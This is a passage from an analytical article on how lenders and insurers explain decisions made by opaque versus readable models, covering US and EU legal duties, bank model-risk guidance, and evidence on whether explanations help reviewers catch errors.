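The case for opaque models is stronger when the data doesn't come as a table. An insurer's photograph of a damaged car has millions of pixels, and a curve for each pixel would explain nothing. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains on images, but argues that developers can still build some readability into the network.

One neural network design learns typical parts of training images, called prototypes. To identify a bird, it compares parts of the new picture with prototypes such as a sparrow's head or throat, then adds up the weighted similarities. The comparisons are part of the calculation, not an explanation added afterwards. Rudin reports that these networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were adapted from. An insurer could use this design to show which earlier dents a new dent resembled. But the network still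 computes similarity in its opaque layers, so the claimant wouldn't learn why two dents counted as alike.

Banks also hold long histories of individual payments. Baesens and colleagues describe PRAGMA, a model from the financial company Revolut that learns directly from raw banking events. Its developers report strong improvements on internal tasks, including credit scoring and fraud detection. A readable model can use the same history only after someone summarises it in inputs such as average balance or number of missed payments, and each summary loses information.

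If the raw-data network is more accurate, the bank can't immediately tell whether the gain came from the opaque model or the additional information. It can find out by adding better summaries to the readable model. In the New York project, the records included free-text repair tickets and cable accounts from as far back as the 1890s, and simple models with carefully constructed inputs were still more accurate. Constructing those inputs took a large team effort, so a bank may reasonably prefer a network that finds the patterns itself.

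### Many models that are almost equally good

Rudin has a theoretical reason for expecting good readable models to exist. Past cases are limited in number, so many different models fit them about equally well. Researchers call these models the Rashomon set. The larger and more varied the set is, the more likely it is to contain a simple model.

This is a good reason to look for one, but it doesn't guarantee success, and Rudin presents it as a theory. Whether a simple model qualifies depends largely on how close "about equally well" has to be. In the study by Baesens and colleagues, logistic regression would qualify on average if a lender tolerated a loss of 0.05 in AUC. It probably wouldn't at a tolerance of 0.01, because their analysis gives an 87 per cent probability that TabPFN-3 is better by more than that. More data should also shrink the collection, because it rules out models that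 fitted a smaller sample by luck. A bank with half a million past borrowers therefore has less reason than a small lender to expect a simple model to match its best one.

Even if a simple model exists, finding it can be a hard computing problem. For the Florida arrest records, a specialised program found the best short rule list in under a minute. Larger problems may take much longer, and many firms have no staff trained to build such models.

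When many models predict equally well, an applicant may get or lose a loan because of which one the lender chooses. Suppose two models each make 100 mistakes on 1,000 applicants. If they make mistakes on different people, they will disagree about 200 applicants. One scorecard might refuse an applicant because of heavy debts, while another that predicts just as well might give more weight to a clean payment record and approve the loan. Both decisions would have exact, readable reasons. Rudin welcomes this variety because experts can choose the model they find easiest to interpret. That is convenient for the lender, but it can hurt applicants whom an equally accurate model would have approved.

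A lender can measure how often this happens. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) trained 100 credit-default models with the same settings but different random seeds, the numbers that control a program's random choices. A lender could do the same, run every applicant near the cut-off through all 100, and send the cases where the models disagree to a credit officer. Applicants could use the same disagreements to challenge a refusal, as Freiesleben and colleagues proposed.

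### What the gap is worth

A higher AUC makes a lender more money only if the better ranking changes who gets a loan. To estimate the gain, the lender can use each model to select the same number of borrowers from the same past applications, then compare the number of defaults. The comparison will be incomplete because nobody knows whether the applicants the lender refused would have repaid.

Suppose a lender approves 7,000 loans a year and an opaque model would cut defaults from 6 to 5.5 per cent. Defaults would fall from 420 to 385. If the lender loses 6,000 on each default, the 35 avoided defaults save

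$$35 \times 6{,}000 = 210{,}000.$$

The lender has to subtract from this saving the cost of computing explanations, testing whether they are faithful and having independent staff check the model. A pretrained model from an outside company may also involve licence fees and new checks whenever the supplier changes it. The lender is 60,000 a year better off if the additional work costs 150,000, but loses 40,000 if it costs 250,000. A bank with 70,000 loans would save 2.1 million at the same rates, while many of the costs would hardly rise, so large lenders have more to gain from a small improvement.

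The saving may be hard to see. Chance alone typically moves the number of defaults among 7,000 loans like these by about 20 in either direction, so one year with fewer defaults wouldn't prove that the new model caused the drop.

The calculation also depends on which readable model the lender started with. If the 6 per cent came from an old scorecard, an EBM might cut it to 5.6 per cent, avoiding 28 defaults and saving 168,000. The opaque model would then avoid only seven more defaults, worth 42,000 a year, which would have to cover all the additional explaining and checking.

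## What must a firm tell a person it turns down?

How much a lender must explain depends partly on where the applicant lives. A US lender must name the main factors behind a refusal but doesn't have to describe how those factors affected the decision. A lender in the European Union must explain how its software used the applicant's data if the applicant asks.

### United States: naming the factors

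Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending. Once a lender has all the information it normally considers, it has 30 days to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, even if the applicant can't see what they have to do with repaying a loan. The CFPB gives "age of automobile" as an example of such a factor.

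The CFPB also says a lender can't give "incomplete application" as the reason if it had enough data to decide. Nor can a lender give only the factors that lowered the applicant's credit score, since it may have refused the loan for other reasons. The Fair Credit Reporting Act often requires lenders to send those factors in addition to the reasons for refusal. That act also applies to insurers and landlords who use credit reports, while Regulation B applies only to creditors.

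The CFPB concluded in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal even if their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), it added that a lender can't tick the nearest item on the checklist in the bureau's sample forms if that item isn't the real reason. If an algorithm rejects an applicant because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be good enough. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would have to give details such as the type of shop or goods.

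The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. The duty to give reasons did not change, because it comes from the act and the regulation. The circulars were policy statements and created no obligations. Their warning against ticking the nearest item also came from the regulation, in the appendix with the sample forms.

The withdrawal removed an official answer about how specific a lender must be when it uses unusual data. A lender can now argue more easily that "purchasing history" is enough, since the commentary accepts a label as short as "length of residence". A lender that gave no reasons at all would have a much weaker case, because the duty to give reasons has no exception for complex models.

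In April 2026 the bureau amended Regulation B, effective 21 July. According to the summary in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the amendments cover disparate impact, statements that discourage people from applying, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The duty to give reasons is not among the listed subjects and remained in place after the amendments took effect.

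The amendments limit what an applicant can do with a reason. Disparate impact occurs when a policy that looks neutral hurts one group more than others. Suppose a network marks people down for using certain shops, and this mostly affects one ethnic group. Regulation B used to allow a claim on that basis unless the lender had a legitimate business need that it couldn't reasonably meet in a less harmful way. The bureau now holds that the act does not allow such claims. According to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), lenders still may not use a neutral factor as a deliberate proxy for race or another protected characteristic, and state laws or the Fair Housing Act may still allow disparate-impact claims. The lender must still disclose the shopping factor, but an applicant who relies on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act would have to prove intent,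 which is much harder than proving a statistical effect.

### European Union: explaining how the data was used

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a firm may let software alone make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects only if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the decision's significance and expected consequences. When the firm relies on a contract or consent, Article 22 also entitles the person to have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

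The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has interpreted these articles in two cases about credit scores. In the earlier case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender had refused a woman credit after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods but, citing trade secrecy, would not disclose what information it used or how it weighted each item. It also argued that its business customers made the actual decisions.

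The court rejected that argument and held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the result. The German court had found that banks refused almost everyone whose score was too low. If the court had accepted the argument, the woman might have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because SCHUFA would have made no decision to explain and a lender generally doesn't know how an agency calculates its scores.

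That did not settle what an agency has to disclose. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her also suggested that her credit standing was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

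An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought the woman who was turned down should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor and the ranges of data that produced the same value. To let her check this, the agency would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same calculation in the six months before and after hers.

The CJEU took a different approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), holding that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and easy to understand. But a firm can't refuse to explain merely because its calculations are complex. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which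 is close to a counterfactual explanation. The court's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that people must be able to understand which of their data the firm used and how.

Dun & Bradstreet had also claimed trade secrecy. The court held that a firm must give the allegedly secret information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a law that generally denied access whenever access would reveal a trade secret.

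This is a sensible way to protect a firm's methods without letting the firm decide what to withhold, but it can be slow. An Austrian court ruled in the customer's favour in October 2019, and more than five years later the courts were still working out what Dun & Bradstreet had to tell her.

### The consumer credit directive and the AI Act

If a credit officer properly considers a file before refusing a loan, the decision is no longer solely automated, and the lender may owe no explanation under Article 15(1)(h). The EU's new consumer credit directive covers more cases because, as Górski points out, it requires only that the assessment involve automated processing of personal data. The borrower can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also ask for human intervention, give their own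 view and request a review of the assessment and the decision. According to *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026), these rights have applied since 20 November 2026. Directives work through national laws, so the details may vary between countries.

Article 86 of the AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. It covers decisions based on the output of high-risk AI systems listed in Annex III. These include systems that assess creditworthiness (except to detect fraud) and systems that set prices for life and health insurance. A person who considers that such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can require the firm to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

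Article 86 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, the general start date for the act given in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) by FPF, a privacy think tank. In July 2026, the European Union (2026) published amendments that postponed the main rules on Annex III systems, including the rules on which systems count as high-risk, until 2 December 2027. They didn't postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter.

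A lender that already uses an AI system will probably have no obligations under Article 86 before December 2027. Under the amended Article 111, the act's rules on high-risk systems apply to a system introduced before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. A private lender could therefore start using a model in November 2027, leave its design unchanged and remain exempt from Article 86 for years. Lenders and regulators may well disagree about whether routine retraining counts as a significant change.

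Refused borrowers may not need Article 86. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and Górski concludes that the consumer credit directive displaces Article 86 for credit scoring. That seems right for ordinary consumer loans. It could matter more to a sole trader who borrows for a business, or to someone whose life insurer uses AI to recommend a price that an employee then approves.

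### The applicant's letters

Suppose the applicant with an income of 4,000, debt payments of 1,800 and an 18-month credit history applies to two lenders. One uses only the overcommitment and short-history rules. The other uses the two-input neural network described earlier, which gives the applicant a risk score of 3, above the limit of 2. Both refuse without human involvement.

In the United States, either lender could send this notice:

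> We cannot approve your loan. The principal reasons are your debt payments in relation to your income and the length of your credit history.

The wording is the same because both systems used the same factors and the lenders don't have to describe how the systems used them. A real network might have 60 inputs, and the lender would have to choose a few to report, using one of the methods described earlier. If a credit agency supplied any of the information, the lender would have to mention that too.

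Under the GDPR, an applicant who asked the first lender for an explanation might receive this:

> We used your monthly income (4,000), your monthly debt payments (1,800) and the length of your credit history (18 months). We treat people as overcommitted if their debt payments are more than 40 per cent of their income, and yours are 45 per cent. We refuse overcommitted applicants who have less than 24 months of credit history. We would have approved your loan if your payments had been 1,600 or less, your income 4,500 or more, or your credit history at least 24 months.

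The lender with the neural network might write:

> We used your monthly income (4,000), your monthly debt payments (1,800) and the length of your credit history (18 months). A statistical model combined these facts into a risk score of 3, and we refuse applications that score above 2. We would have approved your loan if your payments had been 1,400 or less, your income at least 5,143, or your credit history at least 22 months, with the other facts unchanged.

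The second letter follows the court's suggestion about changes in the data, but "combined these facts" describes the procedure in little detail, and a data protection authority could reasonably ask for more.

For the consumer credit directive, each lender would need to add the risks of its method and the borrower's other rights. The lender with the rules could write:

> We refused your application automatically, using a set of rules. The rules do not take borrowing in other countries into account, so the assessment may be inaccurate for people who have recently moved here. You can ask a member of staff to hear your point of view and review both the assessment and the decision.

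The lender with the network could write:

> We automatically refused your application because of its risk score. Our model is based on data about earlier borrowers, so its scores may be wrong for people whose circumstances were rare among them. You can ask a member of staff to hear your point of view and review the assessment and the decision.

If Article 86 applied, the second lender's explanation could be shorter:

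> An AI system estimated the risk of lending to you, and we refused because the estimate was above our limit. The main elements were your debt payments, your income and the length of your credit history.

The first lender might owe nothing under Article 86. The preamble to the AI Act excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, although the 2026 amendments do list expert systems among the types of AI. If the rule engine did count as a high-risk AI system, the lender could write:

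> An AI system applied our lending rules and refused your application. The main elements were debt payments above 40 per cent of your income and a credit history of less than 24 months.

The GDPR letters give the applicant more to work with than the American notice, but they differ from each other too:

| Possible problem | American notice | GDPR letter from the rules | GDPR letter from the network |
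|---|---|---|---|
| The debt figure on file is wrong | The factor is there but the figure is missing | The applicant can see the figure | The applicant can see the figure |
| The lender misapplied its own method | The applicant can't check | The applicant can check with a calculator | The applicant can't check the score |
| The method itself is unreasonable | The applicant can't tell | The applicant can dispute the 40 per cent and 24-month limits | The applicant sees only the limits for their own case |

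Suppose the lender has counted a loan the applicant repaid last year, and the correct debt payments are 1,300. Either GDPR letter would make the mistake easy to spot, and correcting it would reverse both refusals. The American notice would at least direct the applicant to the right subject.

A bad method is harder to discover from the network's letter. This network rates people with six years of credit history as safer if they take on more debt. Printing such a rule in a letter would embarrass a lender, and an applicant could easily challenge it. The network's letter lists only changes that would have helped this applicant, so the lender could send accurate letters for years without any borrower learning how the network treats debt.

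### Explanation or justification

Górski calls technical explanations of this kind a "regulatory fiction", because firms formally comply with the law while customers gain little. For example, the network's letter gives the applicant a target of 22 months but doesn't explain why 21 would be too short.

Górski compares lenders with courts. We expect judges to justify a decision with facts, law and an argument that connects them, not with a description of what their neurons were doing. Górski adds that a Polish court that relies on an expert can't justify its judgment merely by reporting that the expert decided the matter, and that a bank should not justify a refusal merely by citing a credit score. When researchers showed lawyers the output of tools such as LIME and SHAP, the lawyers were unsure what to make of it.

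European authorities have not agreed on what the law requires. According to Górski, Berlin's data protection authority was the first to demand a justification for automated decisions. An Amsterdam appeal court required only the weights that a system used across all cases. A borrower might then learn that income generally counted for half the score, but not that a short credit history had decided their own case. That ruling came before the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, and such weights alone now seem unlikely to be enough.

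A good reply to Górski is that many applicants don't need a justification, because their problem is a mistake in the file. In the 2023 circular, the CFPB said that one purpose of refusal notices is to get lenders' mistakes corrected. The CJEU also held that people must be able to check whether their data is correct, though it based this on the general right to see one's data, not the right to an explanation. An explanation makes this check easier by narrowing down which entries to look at first.

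But the explanation can also draw attention away from the mistake. In the earlier example, the lender truthfully mentions heavy debts but not a missed payment recorded in error. An applicant who wants to find errors should therefore ask for a copy of all the data, whatever the letter contains.

Limited reasons can also expose forbidden factors. The Finnish applicant whose credit score depended on gender and mother tongue needed only the list of factors to see that something was wrong. Such a list is much less useful when the data is correct and the lender may lawfully use every factor, but the policy is unreasonable. Górski's criticism is strongest in those cases.

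A justification from the lender with the rules might look like this, with invented figures:

> Among our past borrowers with debt payments above 40 per cent of income and less than 24 months of credit history, 14 in 100 defaulted, compared with 4 in 100 of our other borrowers. Consumer credit law allows us to consider these circumstances. We have seen no evidence, such as a record of borrowing abroad, that your risk is lower.

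The applicant could send in ten years of foreign bank records, or point out that 86 of those 100 borrowers repaid. The lender with the network could publish the default rate for everyone who scored above 2. That would help justify the limit, but it would not show why this applicant deserved a score of 3.

If that lender copied the first lender's more persuasive justification, its letter would be misleading even if the default figures were correct for its own borrowers, because the network never applied a 40 per cent limit or a 24-month rule. US law requires lenders to disclose the factors they "actually considered or scored", and EU law requires them to explain the procedure "actually applied", so neither allows a lender to replace its actual reasons with more persuasive ones.

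Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications from the case file and the output of explanation tools, with written rules to help keep the drafts accurate. Such a model could easily produce the copied letter above, so someone would have to check each draft against the record of what the scoring system did.

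## What must a firm be able to show reviewers, auditors and supervisors?

Reviewers, auditors and supervisors need evidence about the system that makes thousands of decisions, whereas a refusal letter covers only one. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, is the main statement of what supervisors look for at US banks. The Federal Reserve issued it in April with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7.

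Model risk management is a bank's process for testing, approving and monitoring its models. Under SR 26-2, it depends on "effective challenge", in which experts who did not build a model examine it critically and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed. They assess its conceptual soundness (whether the design, data and assumptions make sense), compare its outputs with what later happened, and monitor it as customers and markets change. The bank normally reviews a model before first using it, and spends more effort on models that affect more money or serve a regulatory purpose.

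Conceptual soundness is hard to show for an opaque model. With a scorecard, a reviewer can ask why a short credit history takes 20 points off an applicant's score. The agencies accept that evaluating a model's theory is not always practical, and suggest "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" as alternatives. A bank could build a readable model on the same data and study the applicants for whom the two models give different results. Matching results would be weaker evidence, because both models may have learned from the same faulty records. Because the agencies wrote "or", a bank could choose benchmarking and never produce an explanation.

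The guidance is not enforceable. The agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

### Three systems in one bank

Suppose a large US bank uses a rule engine to apply its lending policy, a tree ensemble to score applicants, and a language model to read their documents and recommend a decision.

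The tree ensemble is clearly covered. The bank should be able to produce the ensemble's validation reports, monitoring results and entry in the model inventory. If it bought the ensemble from a vendor that keeps the code secret, it still has to understand the design and the development data, and check the results itself. The explanation tool needs its own test. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026), from a US research organisation, includes validating particular explanation techniques in the context where the lender will use them.

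The rule engine is probably outside the guidance, because SR 26-2 excludes deterministic rule-based processes from its definition of a model if no statistical, economic or financial theory underpins their design or use. It also excludes simple arithmetic. SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. The earlier definition in SR 11-7 did not require complexity and also counted mathematical theories.

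That condition is awkward to apply. If a committee chose the 40 per cent limit on debt payments, the engine falls outside the definition, but if an analyst derived the limit from past defaults, it may well fall inside. The bank can't tell which of its systems to validate unless it has recorded where each limit came from.

Excluding simple rules from model validation saves a lot of paperwork, but simple rules can still cause harm. Robodebt's income averaging was spreadsheet arithmetic, and a bank that made the same mistake could reasonably say that it had no model to validate.

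The agencies also left out generative and agentic AI, which they call novel and rapidly evolving, so the guidance does not cover the language model either. They expect the bank's own risk management to determine the controls. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece, supports dropping a framework that did not fit language models but criticizes the agencies for not replacing it. It also notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found that SR 11-7 was a rule despite being labeled guidance. Banks therefore have reason to doubt that examiners will stop asking questions.

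As a result, the system whose reasons are hardest to record has the least specific guidance. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The same bulletin withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

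In November the OCC (2026) partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners. Following an executive order, the framework uses "super intelligence" for what earlier documents called artificial intelligence, so the term includes ordinary chatbots. The framework has sixteen components, from data governance to internal audit, and the OCC considers it more applicable to generative and agentic systems than to the models under SR 26-2.

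The OCC suggests classifying a system more by the damage it could do, how much it decides by itself and how closely people oversee it than by its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. An examiner could therefore look closely at the bank's rule engine even though SR 26-2 does not cover it.

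Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary of the framework, lists explainability as only one of nine factors a bank may consider when it classifies a use. Another is whether a decision can be reversed. The OCC also warns that opacity can make an outcome harder to explain and a breach of the law harder to detect. The framework leaves a bank's existing legal duties unchanged and adds no enforceable ones.

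Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, published its objections to the OCC's AI guidance for banks on 23 November. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports the group's complaint that the OCC ignores the risk of a model rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason, and lets banks decide for themselves how AI affects fair lending. Better Markets also wants the OCC to state that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible, and finds the framework inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk.

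The last complaint has some basis. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category and does not require a bank to have a separate AI risk appetite (a stated limit on how much AI risk it will accept). Yet in Morrison Foerster's summary, the governance component suggests that the board may set one. The complaint about unexplained refusals is less straightforward, because Regulation B already requires lenders to give reasons, whatever the OCC writes. Better Markets has separately called for independent audits of lending models and a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI. The guarantee would partly repeat the Regulation B duty. The audits would add more, because an auditor with access to the model can tell whether the reasons in a letter are the real ones, which an applicant can't do.

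### Canada, the United Kingdom and the Financial Stability Institute

Canada chose a broader scope. *Guideline E-23*, from the country's financial supervisor, OSFI, applies to insurers as well as banks from 1 May 2027. It brings AI models under model risk management, according to the law firm Blakes' *OSFI Releases Final Guideline E-23 for Model Risk Management and AI Use*. When firms asked for more guidance on explainability, OSFI added it at every stage of a model's life, to be applied in proportion to the risk. In response to firms' questions, OSFI also added guidance on how to approve changes to a model that learns continuously. A Canadian bank with the same three systems would find it much harder to argue that the language model was out of scope.

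The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, published principles for model risk in 2023. They took effect in May 2024 for banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. These banks should consider applying the relevant parts to complex rule-based methods that materially affect business decisions, even if these do not count as models. This seems better than the American exclusion because it is based on the rules' effect rather than the theory behind them. Under the principles, a lack of explainability can also make an AI model count as more complex, and so subject to more scrutiny. The Financial Conduct Authority, which oversees how firms treat customers, has relied mainly on its existing duties, such as the duty to deliver good outcomes for consumers.

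Pérez-Cruz and colleagues at the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that advises supervisors, would accept somewhat less explainability in exchange for better performance if the firm manages the risks. According to Global Relay's *BIS Report says regulatory action on AI model explainability is imperative*, they doubt that every complex model can be fully explained, partly because current explanation tools can be inaccurate and unstable.

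For models that calculate capital, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest limiting complex AI to certain types of lending, or setting a floor under the results. If a standard formula requires 100 million in capital and an opaque model produces a figure of 50 million, a floor at 70 per cent of the standard figure raises the requirement to 70 million. This limits the damage from a mistake that nobody can find, even if nobody can explain the model's result. A refused borrower has no comparable protection, because the lender's decision is a yes or no rather than an amount.

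### Can tests of outcomes replace explanations?

Perhaps nobody needs to know how a model works if it predicts well. Hsu, who led the OCC as acting comptroller until February 2025, makes a version of this argument for language models in *How Actionability Can Build Trust in Generative AI*. Hsu compares a conventional model to a mechanical watch that a repairer can take apart. Generative AI can't yet be repaired that way, so Hsu would have supervisors ask whether the bank can see enough to diagnose a failure and fix it. Google, which sells AI services to banks, argues that testing outcomes should come first for AI risk models generally, because explaining particular outputs may not show that the whole model is sound.

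Google has a commercial interest in this position, but the point about soundness is right, as the fraud findings from MiDAS showed.

Back-testing, which compares past predictions with actual results, catches errors of this kind well if they affect many people, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the model's weights. Suppose a model predicts that 5 per cent of 10,000 borrowers, or 500, will default, and 600 do. If borrowers default independently, chance would typically move the number of defaults by about 22 in either direction, so the model is almost certainly wrong. In a recession many borrowers default together, so the bank also has to ask whether the economy or the model caused the excess.

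Errors in rare cases are much harder to detect from outcomes. The two-input network described earlier treats extra debt as a good sign for people with long credit histories. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 borrowers are in this group, and the model puts their risk of default at 5 per cent when it is really 15. About three will default instead of the predicted one, and nobody would notice two extra defaults in the bank's total. Even a reviewer who looked at this group would learn little, because if the model were correct, three or more of the 20 would still default about 8 per cent of the time. A reviewer who could read the network's formula would see the mistake in a minute or two, before anyone defaulted.

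Back-testing is also slow. If the bank counts defaults within twelve months, it needs a year to see the full results of January's loans. If interest rates jump in March, it will go on lending for months with a model fitted to data from when rates were lower. Monitoring can show earlier that applicants' debts have changed, but not whether the model handles the change well. Someone who knows that the model barely distinguishes between fixed and variable rates can predict the problem as soon as rates rise.

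A more serious gap for customers is that back-testing can reveal bad approvals but not wrongful refusals, because the bank observes repayment only by people it lent to. The bank can deal with this by approving a random sample of applicants just below its cut-off. If it lends to 200 of them, 15 per cent default and each default costs 6,000, the experiment costs 180,000, less the interest earned from the other 170. The bank then knows that most applicants just below its cut-off are good borrowers, but it still can't tell which ones.

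The outcome of an individual decision proves very little about whether the decision was sound. A lender may have been reasonable to accept a borrower with an estimated 5 per cent risk of default, even if that borrower later defaults. A good average record also can't show that the debts on a particular file belong to the right person.

Outcome tests can provide most of the evidence when the question is about a portfolio, such as how much money to set aside for losses. A firm should withdraw or repair a model that fails them, however sensible its explanations look. But passing them is not enough for a model that refuses people, because the errors that most concern those people mostly don't show up in the results.

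Hsu's proposal is stronger than back-testing alone because it includes the steps inside a process. In a money-laundering example, the bank replaces the question "is this transaction suspicious?" with ten smaller instructions to a language model. Under separate instructions, the model marks each item on a list of warning signs as true or false, finds linked customers and devices, and later writes a report, checks it and recommends whether to file it. If the recommendation is wrong, a reviewer can find the step that failed and rewrite that instruction.

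This helps more at some steps than at others. A reviewer can check a warning sign against the transactions. But the fourth instruction is to give a risk score with the top five drivers and a percentage weight for each, and a reviewer has nothing to check those percentages against. The model generates them as text, so they have the same weaknesses as its other explanations of itself. Hsu acknowledges that such chains of instructions become brittle as they grow and are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the material the model reads.

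### Do explanations help people catch a model's mistakes?

Banks often respond to these problems by having a person approve each recommendation. This protects customers only if that person notices the model's mistakes, and explanations have helped with this less than hoped.

The best experiment on professionals comes from medicine. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Working alone, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. Predictions from a standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 points if a heat map showed which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. Deliberately biased models cut accuracy by 11.3 points without the heat map and 9.1 points with it. The heat map therefore reduced the loss by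 about a fifth, a difference small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

Showing people how a simple model works can make them worse at correcting its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 2021) reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. People who could see a small model's inputs and weights were better at predicting what it would do. But they were worse at correcting its large mistakes than people who saw only its answer, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Customers in the Financial Conduct Authority's experiment had similar trouble when they saw the decision rule.

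Explanations help when they make the answer easy to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's advice. People accepted wrong advice less often when the maze was hard and the explanation made checking the answer much easier than solving the maze. A credit officer can easily check an explanation such as "the form gives an income of 4,000 but the payslip shows 3,000", whereas checking a chart of Shapley values would take more work than assessing the applicant from scratch.

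These were clinicians and paid volunteers, not credit officers, so a bank should test its own staff. It could plant 50 wrong recommendations among 1,000 real ones, with safeguards to stop any of the planted errors from reaching a customer. If the staff catch 20, they are finding about 40 per cent of such errors, give or take 14 points. An auditor would learn more from that number than from a policy that requires human approval.

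Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, think it more important for firms to keep overall accountability than to have a human in the loop. That seems sensible, because a clerk who approves hundreds of recommendations a day has little chance of catching the errors and would be easy to blame for them.

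### Four uses compared

The same model may be acceptable for one decision and unsuitable for another, because decisions differ in who needs the reasons and when the results arrive.

| Use | Who most needs an explanation | When the firm learns it was wrong | Demand that most limits the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit approval | The applicant | After a year or more, and rarely for refusals | Accurate reasons for each refusal |
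| Insurance pricing | The supervisor | After a year or more of claims | The effect of each factor on prices |
| Fraud blocking | Staff who release payments | Usually within days or weeks | A quick way to check a blocked payment |
| Money-laundering alerts | Investigators and supervisors | Often never | A defence of what nobody investigated |

In credit approval, the notice to the applicant limits which models a lender can use. A lender can use a tree ensemble if it can show that its method of choosing reasons identifies the factors that determined the decision. It would struggle to show this for a language model that reads the whole file and recommends a refusal, because the reasons the model generates may omit those factors.

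Insurers face more questions about the whole price list. Most US states require them to file their rates for at least some types of cover, and prohibit rates that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. A traditional pricing model suits this because it multiplies a base price by a number for each factor. A car policy might start at 500, rise by 20 per cent for a young driver and fall by 10 per cent for a locked garage, giving 540. The supervisor can ask for evidence behind the 20 per cent. In a tree ensemble the effect of youth may differ for every driver, so the insurer has no single number to defend. This pushes insurers towards additive models, even though few customers ask how the price was calculated.

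Fraud blocking allows the most freedom in choosing a model. The software has a fraction of a second to decide, a wrong block usually lasts only until the customer calls, and complaints soon show how well the model works. A detailed explanation could also help thieves work out what to avoid. Staff mainly need to know which payment looked odd so that they can ask the customer about it. An opaque model with a good record is easy to defend for blocking payments, but much harder to defend if the bank also uses it to freeze an account for weeks. The customer may then be unable to pay the rent, and the bank should be able to give a reason the customer can respond to.

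In money laundering cases, the customer usually gets no explanation, because many countries make it an offence to reveal that a bank has reported someone. The authorities need a clear account of the suspicious activity, but an investigator can write it from the transactions without knowing how the model scored them. An opaque model is therefore fairly safe if it only ranks alerts for investigators to read.

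If a model closes alerts that nobody reads, the bank needs to check a large sample to show that few of them should have been reported. Suppose the model closes 50,000 alerts in a year, and investigators examine a random 600 and find nothing to report. The share that should have been reported could still be as high as about 0.5 per cent (3 divided by 600, a standard approximation at 95 per cent confidence), which would mean 250 missed reports. To rule out more than 25, investigators would have to read about 6,000 alerts and again find nothing. A bank that closes alerts under a written rule, such as "the payment is a salary from a verified employer", can at least show the supervisor what it chose to ignore and why.

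## Can rules and learned models be combined without losing the record?

A bank that closes money-laundering alerts under a written rule will probably still want a model to rank the alerts the rule leaves open. It can combine the two and keep an exact record of what the rules did, but the model's own step remains as hard to explain as before. Four designs are common, and the record has a gap in a different place in each:

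| Design | Steps with a trace | Steps without one |
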